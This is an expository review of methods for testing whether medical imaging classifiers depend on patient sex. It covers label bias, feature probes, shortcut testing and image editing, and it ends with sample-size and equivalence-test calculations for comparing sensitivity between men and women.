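Jones and Glocker took several collections of medical images and relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained models on the corrupted labels and tested them on the correct ones. The models got significantly worse only when a network could easily tell the groups apart, as with men and women on chest X-rays. They found no significant harm for photographs of the back of the eye, where the AUC for identifying sex was only 0.64. The likely reason is that a model that can't distinguish the sexes has to learn one rule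 for both, and the men's correct labels keep that rule roughly right when women are mislabelled, whereas a model that can distinguish them can learn a separate, worse rule for women.

Bad labels can also harm fairness more than a shortage of patients. In experiments that deliberately corrupted the data, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that mislabelling sick members of the disadvantaged group affected fairness considerably more than leaving members of that group out of the training data. Balancing the numbers of men and women, as Larrazabal and colleagues recommend, therefore does not address the larger of the two problems.

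The same difficulty arises when developers predict a stand-in for what they care about. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that trains a hiring model on performance reviews, which tend to underrate some groups of employees. The model can pass a fairness check because the check relies on the same reviews. Petersen and colleagues cite a commercial medical tool that used patients' past health costs to measure their need for care. It underestimated the needs of patients who had had less access to care. *The Fragility of Fairness* recommends recalculating the fairness results under different assumptions about how biased the stand-in is, which at least shows how much bias would overturn a reassuring result.

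### How often records carry such bias

The most recent survey, *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026), reviews 41 studies published between 2018 and 2023. Of the 38 that relied only on past medical records, 33 found a significant difference in how men and women were treated, as did 25 of the 29 that adjusted for other differences between patients. In two large studies, women's odds of having coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, were about a third lower than men's.

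These are differences in treatment, and a classifier learns from labels, so the review is only indirect evidence about labels. The connection is fairly close for angiography, though, because doctors use it to find narrowed arteries, and a patient who never has the examination may never get the diagnosis. The differences also run in both directions. Women with dementia were more likely than men to receive medication, and men were less likely to receive a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Veenhuizen and O'Malley stress that they cannot tell whether the differences are unfair or reflect medical need and patients' own choices. Their review is a reason not to assume that records are equally accurate for both sexes, but it does not show how wrong a particular label is.

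Unequal care can also affect which patients enter a dataset. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same symptoms come to a hospital, and 200 of each have narrowed arteries. A dataset includes 80% of the healthy patients, half of the sick men and a quarter of the sick women, which are the rates Pfohl and colleagues used in one of their simulations. The dataset then has 740 men, of whom 14% are sick, and 690 women, of whom 7% are sick. A model that can tell the sexes apart will learn that women have about half the risk of men, although the true risk is 20% for both. Testing it on other patients from the same dataset would make this wrong estimate look correct.

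Some selection is harmless. If a hospital scans mostly older patients and the model knows each patient's age, the best model learned from those scans will still give correct risks for everyone. Selection causes problems when inclusion depends on the disease itself, and the problems are worst when it depends on both disease and sex. Pfohl and colleagues warn that in that case neither a subgroup analysis nor their own weighted comparison can be trusted without explicit assumptions about how patients entered the data.

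The data alone cannot supply those assumptions. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is always possible to construct opposing explanations that fit the same dataset equally well. If fewer women than men in a dataset have a recorded diagnosis, women may get the disease less often, or doctors may more often fail to diagnose it in them. The model should account for a real difference in disease rates, which will persist when the hospital uses the classifier, but it should not repeat a diagnostic error. The paper suggests imagining a clinic without the suspected bias and asking whether the difference would persist there. Answering takes knowledge of the disease and of how the hospital works, and sometimes an ethical judgement.

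### The reply that patients bear the errors either way

Defenders of separate testing can accept most of this and still reply that, as with the missed COVID-19 cases in women, the cause of an error makes little difference to the patient. Bernhardt and colleagues mention this objection and grant that the consequences could be equally harmful.

The phrase "best possible" is also weak because it refers to a fixed set of inputs. In the example with known risks, the men are hard to classify because nothing the model measures separates the sick from the healthy among those at 70% risk. Another blood test or a different kind of scan might. Petersen and colleagues agree that some tasks are harder in one group, but they do not see that as a reason to accept the gap. They argue that near-equal performance will often be achievable without making anyone's results worse, though it may take different and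 better measurements as well as more patients. They cite work on skin disease in which researchers greatly reduced the gap between skin colours by training the models further on biopsy-confirmed cases.

This reply is convincing where the labels are sound. A hospital whose tool misses more men can give the men it clears a second test before anyone explains the difference. Anyone who wants to blame the developer or fix the model does need an explanation, because the remedy depends on the cause. More training data will help a model trained on too few women, but not one whose inputs cannot separate sick women from healthy ones.

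The reply is much weaker when the results are equal and the labels are wrong, because there is no gap to act on. Adding more women to the old Edinburgh records would only have taught a classifier the same mistake more thoroughly. Correcting the labels is necessary but may not be enough to help patients. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, a later study of the new thresholds in routine use, reports that they identified heart damage in five times as many additional women as men. Women were still less likely than men to receive treatment for a heart attack, and later heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths did not fall substantially in either sex.

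## The view that the model's features must be tested directly

A developer who states that a classifier's features are not sex-specific is describing what the network computes. Neither a count of its errors nor an account of how the data arose reveals that computation, so other researchers argue that only tests of the features themselves can support the statement. They also have to settle what it means. For a network that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, "not sex-specific" has at least three meanings:

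| Meaning | In the pneumonia example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not encode sex | Nobody could tell from the network's features whether the patient is a man or a woman | Train a probe to identify sex from the features |
| The model does not use sex | The features may reveal sex, but it does not change the pneumonia score | Change or remove the information about sex and see what happens to the predictions |
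| The same features signal the disease in both sexes | A white patch of a given size points to pneumonia as strongly in a woman as in a man | Train on one sex and test on the other |

A model can meet one of these descriptions and fail another. If breast tissue hides faint patches low in the lungs, a network that relies on such patches would miss more pneumonia in women. Its features would then be sex-specific, even if its scores took no account of sex. Another network might encode sex by computing a detailed outline of the patient's body, but never use that outline in the diagnosis. If the features contain no information about sex, however, a score calculated from them cannot depend on sex, so testing whether they encode sex is a natural place to start.

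### Identifying a patient's group from a disease model

The last step of a typical network is simple. In DenseNet-121, the design that Larrazabal and colleagues used, the earlier layers turn an image into 1,024 features. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. To build a probe for sex, a researcher replaces only that final layer:

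1. Train the network to detect a disease.
2. Freeze it, so that its features can no longer change.
3. Remove the final layer and put a new one in its place.
4. Train the new layer to identify the patient's sex from the same 1,024 features.
5. Measure its AUC on patients from outside the training data.

An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the probe found nothing about sex in the features.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, applied this method to race. They first showed that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot reliably do. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports AUCs of 0.95 or more for Black patients. The researchers then trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease on the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR, without giving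 it patients' race. A probe on its frozen features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. Diagnoses alone could not explain the probe's result, because a model given only the disease labels reached 0.61.

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that disease models risk building such cues into their decisions. They warned that if a model misclassified every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images would be unable to tell. The same concern applies to sex, which networks identify from chest X-rays at least as easily as race.

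### Why a successful probe does not prove use

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, agree that probes can identify these characteristics, but they dispute that this shows what a disease model relies on. Their argument concerns the ways in which two tasks can share features. Take an invented network with just two features, A and B, and four patients:

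| Patient | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick man | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sick woman | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Healthy man | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy woman | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The final layer flags anyone whose A + B is above 2. That includes both sick patients and neither healthy one, and the man and the woman in each pair have the same total. Yet a probe that calculates A − B identifies sex perfectly from the same two features, both of which are necessary for the diagnosis.

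If instead the disease depended only on A and sex only on B, a network trained on the disease would not need to compute B, and the probe for sex would fail. If the data contained only sick men and healthy women, any rule that picked out the sick would also pick out the men, so nobody could tell which of the two the network had learned. A successful probe rules out only the case of separate features. The diagnosis could still merely share features with sex, which may be harmless, or be tied to sex.

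A probe will therefore succeed whenever the model uses information about sex, but its success does not show that the model uses it. The probe has the same form as the final layer, so it could copy that layer's weights and would detect at least any systematic difference in disease scores between men and women. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, which misses no case of use but may raise many false alarms.

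They demonstrated the false alarms by probing networks that could not have learned to use sex. With X-rays from CheXpert, they compared four versions of DenseNet-121:

- one trained to detect 14 conditions in all patients
- one trained to do the same in men only
- one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs
- one with random numbers in place of trained weights

Glocker and colleagues found that a probe identified sex with an AUC above 0.90 from all three trained networks, and well above chance even from the untrained one. The training data for the photograph network included no medical images, and the data for the network trained on men included no X-rays of women, so neither network could have learned a link between sex and disease. Race showed the same pattern, with an AUC for identifying Black patients of 0.78 from both the disease and photograph networks and 0.67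 from the untrained one. These results show that X-rays differ between groups and that almost any rich set of image features preserves the difference. Researchers can therefore learn little from a probe's AUC about what disease training added unless they also probe a network that had no such training.

### Looking for use inside the network

To test whether a network actually uses information about sex to detect disease, Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race at the same time, which forces its features to carry strong information about all three. If sex helped with the diagnosis, disease detection should have improved, but it did not. On CheXpert, the AUC was 0.86 for both "no finding" and fluid around the lungs, compared with 0.87 for both in the network trained on disease alone.

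They themselves raise the objection that the disease network may already encode sex so well that explicit training on sex adds nothing. The AUC for sex was about 0.07 lower with a probe on the disease network than with the network trained on all three tasks, so the disease network held less information about sex than it could have. This only partly answers the objection, because an AUC above 0.90 means the disease network still had a lot of information about sex to draw on.

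With one threshold for everyone, the disease network wrongly labelled 20% of ill women and 20% of ill men in CheXpert as having no finding. The network trained on all three tasks did so for 23% of ill women and 18% of ill men, although its AUC was almost the same for both sexes. There was no such gap in MIMIC-CXR. In at least one dataset, stronger encoding of sex therefore went with a shift in scores that was not visible in the AUC.

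Glocker and colleagues also plotted the 1,024 features using principal component analysis, which condenses them into a few directions along which patients differ most. In the disease network, the leading direction separated sick patients from healthy ones, while men and women overlapped. In the three-task network, the leading direction separated men from women, and differences in disease appeared mainly along the second. This resembles the invented example, where A + B indicates the diagnosis and A − B indicates sex. The researchers caution that such plots can miss weak links, and the plots also omit any differences outside the few directions shown.

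Results for one network may not hold for another. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compares a disease network trained on CheXpert with a foundation model, a general-purpose network trained on a very large dataset so that others can adapt it. Men and women separated clearly along all four leading directions in the foundation model, but not visibly in the CheXpert network. A developer who builds on a foundation model would therefore need to inspect that model, rather than rely on a reassuring plot from a different network.

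### Matched test sets

Differences between patient groups can produce gaps in error rates whatever features a network uses. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled their test set so that White, Asian and Black patients appeared in equal numbers, with similar ages and disease rates. On CheXpert, the network then labelled 20% of ill Black patients as having no finding, down from 23% and level with the other groups. This suggests that the mix of patients had caused that gap. Among patients with fluid around the lungs, the network still detected it in a smaller share of Black patients (72%) than White patients (78%).

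Resampling to match patients by race did not match men with women. Before resampling, the network correctly recognised, for each sex, 79% of the scans without a finding. Afterwards, it recognised 78% for women and 82% for men. Some of that gap may be noise, because resampling duplicates scans without adding new information. To compare the sexes, a developer has to match men and women directly. Even then, a gap that disappears shows only that the matched characteristics accounted for it, and does not identify the features behind the remaining predictions.

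### How much an image reveals about sex

Before interpreting a probe, a researcher also needs to know how much the images reveal in the first place. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call this "subgroup separability". As already mentioned, networks identify sex far more easily from chest X-rays than from photographs of the eye. Skin images fall in between. The AUCs are averages over ten training runs:

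| Images | AUC for identifying sex |
|---|---|
| Photographs of the back of the eye | 0.642 |
| Close-up photographs of skin lesions | 0.723 |
| Chest X-rays from CheXpert | 0.980 |
| Chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR | 0.986 |

These figures are a rough upper limit on how well a probe can predict sex from the images. A probe AUC of 0.90 is therefore unsurprising for chest X-rays, while an AUC of 0.60 for the eye photographs could reflect nearly everything the image contains about sex.

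Jones and colleagues also used probes to compare networks with each other, which is more informative than judging one network alone. The networks came from the relabelling experiment described earlier, in which they marked a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Among networks trained on these corrupted labels, the features encoded the group more strongly when the image type revealed more about it. There was no significant association among networks trained on the original labels. This fits the earlier explanation that networks trained on the corrupted labels learn a separate rule for the mislabelled group. The evidence rests on only eleven combinations of dataset and characteristic, and it is indirect because none of the tests removed the group information to see whether the predictions changed.

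A probe can also respond to something that is only correlated with the characteristic. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks predicted age and sex accurately across hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate, generalized poorly to other hospitals, and seemed to rely on other traits that differ between racial groups. A probe for sex could likewise respond to heart size or body size, which a doctor might legitimately want a disease model to use.

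### Removing sex from the features

Removing information about sex and measuring how much performance drops comes closer to testing whether a classifier uses it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, with six foundation models and 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each feature, they estimated the part that a patient's sex could predict and subtracted it. They then retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained and calculated how much its AUC fell.

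They repeated this for 24 patient characteristics and ten findings. Sex was the easiest characteristic to identify, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC for detecting disease by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to identify, with an AUC of 0.774, and removing it lowered the AUC for detecting disease by 0.018, the largest drop.

The strength of a characteristic's association with the findings explained about half of the variation in these losses, while how easily a probe could identify the characteristic explained very little. Heart failure is associated with several of the ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs, but sex was only weakly associated with them. The result may therefore reflect MIMIC-CXR as much as the models. In a collection where most patients with a disease were men, sex would be a more useful clue, and removing it could cause larger losses.

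Removing characteristics did not close the gaps between groups either. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and age together, the AUC fell by 0.026, but on average the gaps between men and women and between age groups did not change. The AUC gap between racial groups averaged 0.069, yet removing race lowered the AUC by only 0.0015. A model can therefore perform unequally across groups without relying noticeably on group membership, for instance because the disease looks different in each group.

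The method removes only the part of each feature that a straight-line formula can predict from sex. A more flexible probe still identified sex from the cleaned features with an AUC of 0.97. The study's simple classifier could not use this remaining information, but a more complex one might, and so might a network that a hospital retrained on its own scans. Kim and colleagues also tried a stronger removal method on five characteristics. Sex and race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth of the effect of heart failure, but these effects were no longer practically zero. Because the researchers measured overall AUC, they could have missed a change that raised some patients' scores and lowered others'.

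### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, intervene earlier, during training. They train many versions of a model that encode a characteristic to different degrees, and check whether the performance gap between groups changes with the strength of the encoding. If the gap grows as the encoding gets stronger, the characteristic is probably acting as a shortcut. Otherwise, the gap probably has another cause.

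Brown and colleagues controlled the encoding by adding a second final layer, which predicts the characteristic from the same features that the disease layer uses. Training uses each layer's errors to correct the earlier part of the network. Multiplying the second layer's corrections by a positive number increases the information the features carry about the characteristic, and multiplying by a negative number reduces it. They trained 125 networks, using 25 multipliers with five random starting points each. For each network, they measured the encoding with a probe, the AUC for the disease, and how much error rates changed from one group to another.

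Their main example was age, in networks that look for fluid around the lungs on the NIH X-rays. They ran the test on three versions of the training data:

- In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without. The gap in performance was slightly larger in networks that encoded age more strongly, with a correlation of 0.22 (1 would be a perfect match).
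- In a biased version, they dropped scans until patients with fluid were 11 years older. The correlation rose to 0.67.
- In a balanced version, where both groups had similar ages, they found no significant correlation.

The same experiment showed that little can be learned from encoding alone. Brown and colleagues selected networks whose probes estimated age about equally well, to within roughly nine years. Performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of patients' age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

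The test can also provide evidence against a suspected shortcut. One model that identifies skin conditions encoded age strongly and was less sensitive to acne in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, so the model might have been using age as a shortcut. Varying how strongly the model encoded age, however, did not consistently change the gap in sensitivity. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, including acne that looks different in older people and uneven label quality. The correlation between age encoding and the gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07), so the test did not rule out a weak shortcut.

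They call a characteristic a shortcut only if it affects the gap between groups without considerably improving performance. Using sex to predict breast cancer would not count, because the disease is far more common in women and a model that ignored sex would make worse predictions. Somebody still has to decide how much improvement is "considerable", and that is a medical judgement.

Brown and colleagues demonstrated the method on age and race but not sex, although it should work the same way. It detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its size. They warn that it can mislead when a group is small, because the gap itself is then uncertain. A shrinking gap is also hard to interpret. Removing age information from the features can damage disease detection, so the gap may close partly because the network has become worse for the group on which it performed best. They excluded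 networks with an AUC below 0.8, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

### Comparing thousands of models, and moving them to new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested the link between encoding and gaps on a larger scale by training 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with different tasks, training methods and settings. For each network, they measured how well a probe identified the patient's group, including sex, and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. For a collapsed lung, networks that encoded sex more strongly had larger gaps between men and women, with a correlation of 0.59.

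Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network can encode sex without using it. Their networks also differed in many other ways, and another factor, such as training length, could have increased both the encoding and the gap. The correlation is therefore consistent with the networks using sex but does not show that they did.

Their results at other hospitals make a better case for looking at features. In one example, they trained a network on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no finding. On CheXpert patients, the rates at which it wrongly labelled ill men and ill women as healthy differed by 0.1 percentage points. On MIMIC-CXR, the gap was 3.2 points, because the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men. A developer with only the CheXpert results could reasonably have reported equal performance.

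They found that in five of 16 combinations of task and characteristic, networks with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. They then compared several rules for choosing a network to use at new hospitals when a developer has data from only one. The comparison covered 42 combinations of new dataset, task and characteristic, and included only networks with good overall performance. Choosing the network whose features could least be used to predict the patient's group led to smaller gaps in the new datasets, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

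This is the strongest evidence for feature tests, because it concerns gaps that a comparison at the developer's own hospital would not find. The size of the advantage matters more than its reported p-value, which is below 10⁻⁹³. A test on 42 combinations could not produce a p-value that small, so the calculation probably treated 1,000 resampled versions of the results as separate evidence. The finding is an average over sex, race and age, and does not show that a low AUC for sex would protect women in any particular case.

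### Training on deliberately skewed data

Another approach is to create a shortcut on purpose and test whether a network uses it. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, did this with brain MRI scans from ADNI, a large public study of Alzheimer's disease. They first confirmed that networks could identify sex from the scans, with scores between 0.87 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then trained Alzheimer's classifiers on data in which most patients with the disease were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other, and tested them on data with the pattern reversed. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on data with the same mix of men and women as the test set.

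The classifiers trained on skewed data performed worse on the reversed test set, especially on patients with Alzheimer's. Accuracy generally fell for combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training, as one would expect if the classifiers were partly using sex to diagnose the disease.

Achara and colleagues also tried to identify the brain regions involved in the shortcut. They used GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, to rank brain regions by their contribution. They then compared the regions that became more important when they skewed the training data with the regions that were more important for identifying sex than for diagnosing Alzheimer's. In the experiments on sex, the rank correlations between the two lists ranged from 0.59 to 0.85.

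Those correlations look stronger than they are because the researchers obtained both lists by subtracting the rankings of the same ordinary Alzheimer's classifier, which can make two unrelated lists resemble each other. In a further statistical test that allowed for this, the result remained significant for only one of the two datasets skewed by sex. The drop in performance is more convincing evidence than the maps.

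The experiment shows that an Alzheimer's classifier can learn to use sex as a shortcut when sex predicts disease in the training data, and that it performs worse when that link changes. It doesn't show that classifiers trained on ordinary data do the same. Few real hospitals would see the link reverse as sharply as it does in this test set.

### Editing the image

A more direct test is to change a patient's apparent sex and nothing else. A researcher uses an image-generating model to alter a woman's chest X-ray in small steps until a separate classifier identifies the patient as a man. The disease classifier then scores both versions. If the threshold is 0.50 and the pneumonia score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the edit alone has changed the patient's result from cleared to flagged. Repeating the comparison on many patients, and editing men's images as well, would show whether scores shift consistently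 with apparent sex.

Editing an image to change the patient's apparent sex and comparing the classifier's scores can provide evidence that the classifier uses information about sex, whereas a probe can show only that the model encodes it. The test also works on a finished classifier, because the researcher only has to submit images and record scores. However, it assumes that the edit changes nothing except apparent sex. An edit that makes the chest look male may also enlarge the heart or darken part of the lungs, and the score could change because the apparent disease changed. Someone with medical training would need to check that the edited images still show the same illness.

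An edit can also miss the signs of sex that the disease classifier uses. The generator makes whatever changes alter the output of the classifier that identifies sex. That classifier may rely on body hair or a marker at the edge of the image, while the disease classifier responds to the shape of the ribs. The disease scores would then stay the same even though the disease classifier uses sex. Unchanged scores are therefore weak evidence that the disease classifier does not use sex, unless the edit is shown to have altered every visible sign of sex.

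### Training on one sex and testing on the other

The remaining meaning of "not sex-specific" is that the same features signal the disease in men and women. None of these tests settles whether that is true, but researchers can examine it by training a classifier on one sex and testing it on the other. If the signs of the disease differed between the sexes, a rule learned from men should work less well on women.

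Dsouza, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A4-MR*, ran this test with a foundation model for MRI scans that GE HealthCare developed. They froze the model and trained small classifiers on its features to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's from healthy people, using scans from ADNI. These classifiers are probes for the disease and not for sex. One learned from women only, one from men only and one from everyone. Their AUCs were:

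| Trained on | AUC in women | AUC in men |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Men only | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| Everyone | 0.870 | 0.892 |

The classifier trained on men did slightly better than the one trained on women when tested on either sex, but neither difference was significant. Both classifiers did worse than the one trained on everyone. Dsouza and colleagues conclude that the model needs more data rather than separate training for each sex. The result supports the idea that Alzheimer's looks much the same in men and women in this model's features.

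The same test gave different results for other models and tasks. With features from a model called MedImageInsight, the women-only classifier did 9.2 points worse on women than the men-only one, on a 100-point scale. Sex-specific signs would produce the opposite result, and the gap may reflect differences in the training samples. With another model, MRI-CORE, a classifier for liver cirrhosis trained on men did 6.4 points worse on women. For estimating age from a brain scan, training on the other sex gave worse results with every model. A developer can therefore call a set of features "not sex-specific" only for a particular task.

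The test also covered only the last stage. Dsouza and colleagues trained the small classifiers on one sex, but the foundation model they used had already learned from scans of both. When Larrazabal and colleagues trained whole networks on one sex, performance on the other fell. The two findings are compatible, because a diagnostic rule may transfer between the sexes when its features were learned from both but not when they were learned from men alone. The two studies also examined different organs with different kinds of scan.

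ADNI contributed only 339 patients with Alzheimer's, so the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the classifiers were equivalent. Two classifiers can also perform equally well for different reasons. Alzheimer's shrinks several parts of the brain, so a classifier trained on women could rely mainly on one region while a classifier trained on men relied on another. If both regions shrink in everyone with the disease, each classifier would work on either sex. Comparing the weights the two classifiers give each feature would help show whether they follow the same rule.

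### Who can run these tests

Most of these methods need access that only the developer has. Probing a network or removing information from its features requires access to those features, and shortcut testing requires training the model dozens of times. A hospital with a finished product can usually only submit original or edited images and check the results.

That division is reasonable, since developers make the claims about features. But passing every feature test does not show that the tool works for patients. Glocker and colleagues, who proposed several of these methods, conclude that no inspection tool can replace the evidence from well-designed validation studies, which measure how often the classifier is right on representative patients.

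## Whether small groups of men and women can show equal performance

A validation study can show how often a classifier is right for men and for women only if it includes enough of each. Developers often test on a few dozen men and women, find no statistically significant difference, and report similar performance. But the classifier may perform similarly for both groups, or the study may be too small to detect a difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe confusing the two as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

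### Seven errors in 44 men and thirteen in 57 women

The Parkinson's study that called speech error rates of 15.9% and 22.8% "comparable" shows how little a small test can settle. Its classifier does not diagnose the disease. It grades home recordings of people reading a few sentences aloud as poor, borderline or good, so that unusable recordings never reach a diagnostic model. On the test recordings it gave the wrong grade for 7 of 44 men and 13 of 57 women. (Those counts add up to 101, although the paper lists 100 test recordings, but one recording makes no difference here.)

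The gap is 6.9 percentage points. To find out how far chance could have moved it, a researcher calculates its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the study were repeated with new people:

√(0.159 × 0.841 / 44 + 0.228 × 0.772 / 57) = 0.078, or 7.8 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from 8 points in women's favour to 22 points in men's. The data are therefore consistent with a classifier that works slightly better for women or one that fails them far more often than it fails men. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.39, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But if the true gap were 7 points, a study of this size would give a significant result only about one time in seven.

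The direction of the gap also depends on how borderline recordings are counted. When they were counted as good, the classifier made four errors in 44 men and one in 57 women. None of the p-values for sex fell below 0.16. The same speech test did find a significant gap between White and non-White participants, so it could detect a large difference, but this doesn't show that it could detect a difference of 7 points.

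Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, list three explanations for a clean result from a fairness check: there is no disparity, the check covered the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. The printed output looks the same in all three cases.

### The number of diseased patients is what counts

The total number of patients in a test of a diagnostic classifier can be misleading, because healthy patients add no information about sensitivity. Suppose a test includes seven diseased men and seven diseased women, and the classifier catches five of the men and three of the women. The sensitivities are 71% and 43%, with confidence intervals of 36–92% and 16–75%. Even if the classifier had caught all seven men and only three of the women, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.07, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference.

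A developer can work out beforehand how many patients a study needs. The calculation uses the smallest gap worth finding, for example a sensitivity of 85% in men and 80% in women, and the power, which is the chance that the study finds a gap of that size statistically significant. Power is conventionally set at 80%.

1. The test calls a gap significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
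2. The observed gap varies around the true one. To pass that mark in 80% of studies, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true gap must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors.
3. With n diseased patients of each sex, the standard error is √((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / n), or √(0.2875 / n).
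4. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.8 × √(0.2875 / n) gives n = 2.8² × 0.2875 / 0.05², or about 900.

The study needs about 900 diseased men and 900 diseased women. If 10% of patients have the disease, a developer who tests every patient who arrives needs about 9,000 of each sex, or 18,000 in all. The table shows how large the gap must be for smaller studies to detect it reliably, assuming sensitivity is 85% in men and lower in women.

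| Diseased patients of each sex | All patients tested, at a 10% base rate | Smallest gap in sensitivity found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 340 | about 40 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 24 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | 16 points |
| 375 | 7,500 | 8 points |
| 900 | 18,000 | 5 points |

The first row is close in size to a study of depression in voice messages by Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026), whose test set has 17 women and 16 men with depression. By choosing their cases from a large collection, the Oldenburg radiologists reached the 375 in the fourth row without testing 7,500 patients per finding. This works as long as the chosen cases resemble the diseased patients a hospital would see.

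Specificity is usually easier to compare, because most patients are healthy. In a test of 1,000 men and 1,000 women at a 10% base rate, the 900 healthy patients of each sex are enough to detect a drop in specificity from 90% to about 86%. Only 100 patients of each sex have the disease, so sensitivity would have to drop by 16 points for the test to detect it. If neither measure differs significantly between the sexes, the developer therefore has much stronger evidence about false alarms than about missed disease.

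In simulations, whether a gap is statistically significant depends heavily on group size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 0.15 in subgroups of different sizes, and its method detected the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the subgroup and about 95% with 120. Roy and colleagues compared patients on 15 characteristics, including sex, for 16 invented diseases. The number of diseases in which a characteristic produced a significant gap had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and of 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the data could detect.

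### Showing that a gap is small enough

A developer who wants to claim equal performance can use an equivalence test, which assumes that there is an important gap until the data rule it out. An ordinary test assumes that there is no gap until the data show one, so a company is more likely to pass if it collects less data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which concerns insurance, argues that an equivalence test is the right standard for an audit because a company should have to demonstrate compliance.

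No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, so the developer first has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where researchers treat 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale as the smallest difference that matters because patients begin to report feeling slightly better at that point. The margin for a classifier can also be based on what matters to patients. With a margin of 5 points in sensitivity, a tool could pass while missing up to 50 more cases per 1,000 women with the disease than per 1,000 men with it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous a missed case is.

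The most common procedure is two one-sided tests. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a standard introduction to it. With a 5-point margin, one test checks whether the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more in men's favour, and the other checks whether they rule out a gap that large in women's favour. The groups count as equivalent only if both gaps are ruled out. When each test allows a 5% chance of error, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% because it leaves 5% on each side.

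Suppose that the true sensitivity is 85% in both sexes. The number of diseased patients of each sex needed to show equivalence within 5 points is

(1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 870

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval. The 1.28 replaces the earlier 0.84 because the study can now fail by chance in either direction, so an 80% chance of success leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side. At a 10% base rate, the developer again needs more than 17,000 patients.

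The figure of 870 diseased patients of each sex also assumes that the true sensitivities are equal. If they were 85% and 83%, the developer would need about 1,850 of each sex, because the true gap would be only 3 points from the 5-point margin. With equal sensitivities, a 10-point margin would cut the number from 870 to about 220. A wider margin makes success much easier, so the developer has to fix the margin before anyone sees the results.

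Significance and equivalence are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible. In these invented results, the margin is 5 points:

| Diseased patients of each sex | Sensitivity, men and women | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71%, 43% | −13 to 59 | No | No |
| 900 | 85%, 85% | −2.8 to 2.8 | No | Yes |
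| 900 | 85%, 78% | 4.0 to 10.0 | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 85%, 84% | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

If a developer reports only "no significant difference", the result could be the one in the first row or the second. In the last row, an ordinary significance test would find a significant difference, though the gap hardly matters.

For the Parkinson's speech test, the 90% interval for the difference between men and women runs from 6 points in women's favour to 20 points in men's. This result would show equivalence only if the accepted margin were about 20 points, which is nearly as large as the error rate in women.

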